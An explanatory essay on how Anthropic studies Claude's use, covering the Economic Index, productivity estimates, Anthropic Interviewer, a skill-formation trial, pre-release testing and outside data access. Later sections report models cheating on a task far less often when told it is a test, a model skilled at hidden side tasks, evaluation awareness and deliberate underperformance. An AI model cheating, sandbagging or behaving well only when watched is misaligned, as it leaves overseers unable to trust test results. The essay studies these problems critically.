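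The 1.8-point estimate assumes that everyone in the economy adopts AI within ten years and that the models don't improve in that time. It also assumes that the tasks people bring to Claude are typical of all tasks with the same name, although people probably choose the ones they expect Claude to do well. As TIME pointed out, workers must also spend the time they save on more work rather than on family or chores. Tamkin and McCrory call the estimate an exercise, not a prediction. They think it could be roughly a lower bound, since the models will improve.

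A more basic problem is that Claude supplied most of the numbers. It estimated how long each task takes with and without Claude, and how much of the working week the task takes up. Tamkin and McCrory checked its estimates against 1,000 software tasks for which developers had recorded the actual time. Claude ranked the tasks by length almost as well as the developers had in advance, with a rank correlation of 0.44 against their 0.50. It was further behind at judging how much longer one task would take than another, with a correlation of 0.46 against their 0.67, though the developers knew the projects well and Claude saw only a title and a description. It overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. The test covered only software, and only the time a task takes without Claude. Tamkin and McCrory had no recorded times to check Claude's estimates of how long users spent with it.

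That half matters a great deal, because Claude can't see what people do after they close the chat. Suppose a paralegal needs 90 minutes to summarise a contract, and does it with Claude in 18. The saving is 1 − 18/90, or 80%. If she then spends 30 minutes checking the summary against the contract, the total is 48 minutes and the saving is only 47%. The growth estimate falls even more, because its formula uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two times, which drops from ln(90/18) = 1.61 to ln(90/48) = 0.63. If every task involved unseen extra work in this proportion, the 1.8 points would shrink to about 0.7.

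Tamkin and McCrory acknowledge this gap and say their figures probably overstate current savings somewhat. They note that controlled trials have mostly found smaller savings, from 14% to 56%, and that one trial with software developers found none. Anthropic has since lowered the growth estimate to about 1.0 points to allow for tasks that Claude gets wrong, according to gend.co's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Productivity*. Outside Anthropic, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) adopts the same ratio of time without AI to time with it.

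Tamkin gave one of his few public explanations of why he does this work in an interview with TIME about the study. He said that productivity growth was good for the economy, but that the technology might also affect the labour market, and that he and McCrory wanted to "just add more facts to the conversation". The study had no findings on unemployment, which Amodei had warned could reach 20%. McCrory said they had not yet looked at whether AI was displacing workers.

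### The Index in 2026

The 2026 reports address some of the economists' objections. In January, Anthropic (2026) added measures of whether Claude succeeded at a task, how complex the task was, and whether it was for work, study or personal use. Fradkin had asked for a measure of success, but Claude also makes this judgement. Tamkin co-wrote the January report but is not one of the five authors listed for the March report in Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026). By then he had moved to alignment research, so he probably contributed to the later figures more through the method he designed than through new work.

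In February 2026, augmentation made up 53% of Claude.ai conversations, up from 52% in November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening*. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use had also become more varied, with the ten most common tasks making up a smaller share.

The latest report, from June, covers both ordinary chats and longer jobs that Claude carries out with little supervision. Anthropic (2026) found that about 35% of conversations were personal on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, so Benzell was right that a good deal of use isn't work. The report also shows how much the product affects delegation. A typical chat that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, produced one from a single request.

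For the first time, Anthropic also asked users about their work and linked the answers to their usage, for about 9,700 people. Managers made up 23% of them, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Managers mostly use Claude for other things, which may explain why Fradkin and Benzell saw so little management in the original data. Of those surveyed, 86% said AI had made them faster, and 10% thought they were likely to lose their jobs within a year. The people who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and prospects, though Anthropic can't rule out that enthusiasts simply delegate more. It also left out anyone with fewer than five sessions, so the survey provides little evidence about workers who tried Claude and gave up.

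## What can usage data not show, and can it replace tests of imagined harms?

When a paralegal spends half an hour checking Claude's summary against the contract, Anthropic can't see that work. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit in the Clio paper, writing in a passage Field quotes that Clio analyses patterns within conversations, "not how these conversations translate into real-world actions or impacts". McCain told Field that researchers are "left to sort of guess what the actual impact on society will be", which makes some of the most important problems hard to study.

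Besides working time, usage data can miss what happens to people outside their chats. A user in South Korea told Anthropic that they had confided in Claude when a friendship became strained, and had lost the friend as a result. Clio would probably have filed those chats under something like relationship advice, and there may have been nothing wrong with any of them. An American writer said that a former employer had replaced them with an AI. If that employer used Claude, its conversations would have looked like ordinary requests for copy.

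Both stories come from Anthropic Interviewer, a version of Claude that interviews people. Anthropic built it to learn what happens after a chat, which it could find out only by asking people. Claude drafts an interview plan from the researchers' questions, and staff edit it. Claude then interviews each person for 10 to 15 minutes, adapting its follow-up questions to their answers, and helps the researchers analyse the transcripts.

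Anthropic (2025) first tried this in interviews with 1,250 professionals from crowdworking sites. 65% described AI's main role in their work as augmentation and 35% as automation, whereas the Economic Index at the time classified 47% of Claude use as augmentation and 49% as automation. People may rework Claude's answers after the chat, as the Index team suspected, or they may like to think of themselves as more involved than they are. The interviews can't show which explanation is right. They are more useful for learning things that people don't type into a chat. A fact-checker said they hid their use of AI from colleagues who disliked it, and a mathematician said that checking AI's output took as much time as AI had saved.

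In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to take part, and 80,508 people from 159 countries did, in 70 languages. According to its *What 81,000 people want from AI* (2026), half mentioned saving time. About 18% mentioned losing time to checking or to rising expectations at work, and nearly all of that group were speaking from experience. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average participant to have seen AI weaken someone's thinking, presumably their students'. Saffron Huang led the project, and Tamkin is not listed as an author.

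The interviews are a good answer to the complaint that Anthropic knows nothing about life outside the chat, but they have their own bias. Everyone in the larger study was an active Claude user, so people who had given up on it were missing again. Claude asked about hopes before worries and also sorted the answers into categories. A lawyer who fears losing the ability to read contracts unaided also can't say how well they would read contracts if AI had never existed.

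### Did AI cause it?

Suppose Clio showed that programmers who hand whole tasks to Claude also ask it a lot of elementary questions. Delegating might have stopped them from learning, or people who know less might delegate more. Collecting more conversations wouldn't separate these explanations, because the users chose how to use Claude. To separate them, a researcher has to randomly assign how programmers use it.

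Tamkin has helped to run such an experiment. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Tamkin studied programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. The paper has only two authors, so it is a better guide to Tamkin's interests than the Clio paper.

The researchers recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who had used the programming language Python at least weekly for over a year. None of them knew Trio, a Python library for writing programs that run several tasks at once. After a ten-minute warm-up, everyone had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Only one group had an AI assistant beside their code, which could produce a correct solution on request. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The researchers had told them to expect the quiz, but also to work as fast as they could.

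The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Anthropic describes this as scoring "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the other group's score. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some people in the AI group spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

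The researchers also went through screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated all the coding | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a little, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Relied on it to debug or check code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Generated code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
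| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked conceptual questions scored nearly as well as those who coded by hand, but they chose that approach themselves and may simply have been better programmers. Like usage data, this part of the trial can't show whether the way people used AI caused the result, and Anthropic acknowledges this. The newsletter Engineer's Codex points out that the best score in the table comes from two people. It also objects that the quiz had no questions on writing code, the thing AI helps with most, and that absorbing a 35-minute tutorial is hardly "skill formation".

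The objection to the title is fair, since Anthropic acknowledges that a quiz taken minutes later may not predict what someone knows in a year. The objection to the quiz is weaker, because the researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise AI-written code, which requires reading it and finding its mistakes.

The trial and Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Claude cuts the time for a typical task by about 80% can both be right, because AI could save a great deal of time on familiar work and very little when someone first uses Trio. Anthropic similarly says that the earlier study covered tasks people already knew how to do, while the trial covered learning something new. That is plausible, although Claude had no way to check what each user knew. The trial also gave everyone the same task and timed them, whereas the 80% figure is based on tasks that users chose and times that Claude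 estimated.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports that newer cohorts of learners practise in a style that resembles working with AI. Its records can't establish that AI caused the change, so it cites Shen and Tamkin's trial as its "causal anchor". Usage data and trials can complement each other in the same way. The Index can show how often users simply hand over a task, and the trial suggests what a beginner might lose by doing so. Neither shows how many of those users were trying to learn.

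### Harms too rare or too new to appear

Imagine that one conversation in every 10 million gives someone real help with a biological weapon. The chance that a random sample of *n* conversations contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^*n*.

For a sample of one million, this is about 10%, so nine times out of ten the analysts would have nothing to find. Otherwise, they would probably have one conversation, and the research version of Clio drops any cluster that small. More likely, the conversation would be grouped with thousands of chemistry questions, under a description that fits the rest of them. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Clio still puts each of these in a single cluster, so a dangerous request in the middle of a long, ordinary chat is even easier to miss.

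If Anthropic increased its sample to 30 million conversations, the chance of catching at least one would rise to 95%, and Clio could process them for about $15,000 at 2024 prices. The safety version also has no minimum cluster size. But staff would still have to notice three or so conversations among 30 million. The practical way to do that is to have a model first pick out everything related to biological weapons, as Anthropic did with politics before the 2024 elections. Somebody then has to think of biological weapons in advance, so staff would be searching for a harm they had already imagined rather than discovering one from the bottom up.

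A model that nobody has used yet has no usage data to show what harm it might do. This is the strongest reason to test for dangerous abilities before a model is released, because with a weapon, the first evidence in the usage data might be an attack. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in 2025, several developers tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before release.

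Tests can also reveal abilities that would make later observation less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 was among its best models at carrying out hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. Watching ordinary use would be a poor way to discover this ability. METR (2026) assessed a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before release and judged, with some uncertainty, that it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. Conversations with existing customers could hardly have answered that question before the release.

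### When a model suspects a test

Testing before release has weaknesses too. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous abilities. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice.

Anthropic's November 2026 findings on Mythos 5.2 show how common it has become for a model to suspect that it is being tested. The company audited the model's behaviour in many artificial situations. An investigator examined the model's internal activity for signs of this suspicion, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the suspicion was connected to something the model chose to do. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026,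 *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*).

According to cheema, Anthropic hardly estimates how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, or in which direction. If a model suspects a test but behaves exactly as it otherwise would, the suspicion is no great problem for the tester. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 earlier in 2026, it found that the model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had "only modest behavioral effects" so far.

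A small outside experiment suggests that the effects may no longer be modest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7%, so a test using only that version would have missed about four-fifths of the cheating. The same line lowered the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

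The problem is worse for tests of honesty or fairness than for tests of ability. If a model writes a working attack on a computer system during a test, it has the ability, whether or not it recognized the test. It could hide that ability only by failing on purpose. But a model can look honest or fair just by behaving well when it recognizes a test. A recent model might well recognize the tidy questions in Tamkin's 2023 discrimination test as a test, and its answers might then be fairer than those it gives a real landlord.

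Usage data has a clear advantage over tests because it records people really using the model. Developers could write more realistic tests from the requests that Clio finds, or compare how often a model cheats in tests with how often it cheats when customers use it. For that comparison, they would still need a reliable way to recognise cheating in conversations that they can't read. Usage data can show that a test was misleading, but it can't replace tests for a model that nobody has used or a harm that must not happen even once.

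### Who decides what outsiders see?

Tamkin's case relies on the people who hold the records to look for awkward facts and publish them. In *We still don't know how people are really using AI* (2026), researchers complain that Anthropic and OpenAI release only the data they want others to see. One of them, Anka Reuel, says of the companies' data that "there is no independent source to corroborate it".

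In August 2026, Anthropic reported a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, which was its most serious attempt to answer this complaint. The company believes this was the first time outsiders had run public, independent studies of an AI company's usage data. Academic economists helped write OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, but they did so with OpenAI staff.

The researchers saw only categories of conversations from April and May 2026 and the size of each category, not the conversations themselves. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), they were free to publish findings that embarrassed the company, and Anthropic has released the data they used.

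The Stanford group produced the most surprising result. In over half of the conversations, people delegated something consequential, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, especially when they wanted legal or financial guidance. Earlier research had suggested that people give AI their low-stakes chores and keep the important work. In nearly three-quarters of the conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. This is compatible with delegating consequential work, since someone can direct Claude closely while it drafts their tenancy agreement. But Claude classified which work was consequential, and nobody could check its classifications against the conversations.

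The Oxford group found that users tended to be more positive when Claude was warmer and to push back when it refused. Neither result shows which came first. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time. METR also compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with times recorded in an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated, which gives some support to the method Tamkin and McCrory used. Both groups were still writing up their work in August.

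Anthropic still limited what the researchers could study. It chose three groups it already knew and trusted. The samples excluded business customers, and the Claude Code samples included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Anthropic's staff reviewed every cluster and had the final say on what to share. They redacted or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly ones that described how users got round Claude's safeguards, and told the researchers why. They also withheld all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because they suspected that its wording had produced misleading categories.

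There are decent reasons for each of these decisions. Instructions for evading safeguards are dangerous to publish, and a badly worded question can mislead people. But Anthropic judged which clusters were dangerous and which question was bad, and outsiders can't examine what it removed. The outside researchers could practise their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude data, because people use WildChat more for casual and creative purposes. Anthropic's staff can spend weeks refining a question on Claude data, while the outside researchers effectively had one attempt.

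The pilot partly answers the researchers' complaint, because outsiders chose what to ask and could publish conclusions that Anthropic disliked. But their data came through Anthropic's system and review, so it can't serve as the independent source that Reuel wants. Surveys such as Humlum's in Denmark can provide one, to the extent that people remember and report their use accurately.

Companies also have some control over tests. METR drafted the summary of its Mythos 5.2 assessment, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. But once a model is on sale, anyone who can pay for access can test it, as peralice did within days and without asking Anthropic, while researchers still need an invitation to study how people use it. The pilot took from February to August 2026, and Anthropic found it slow and expensive enough that it has yet to decide how far it can expand the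 programme.
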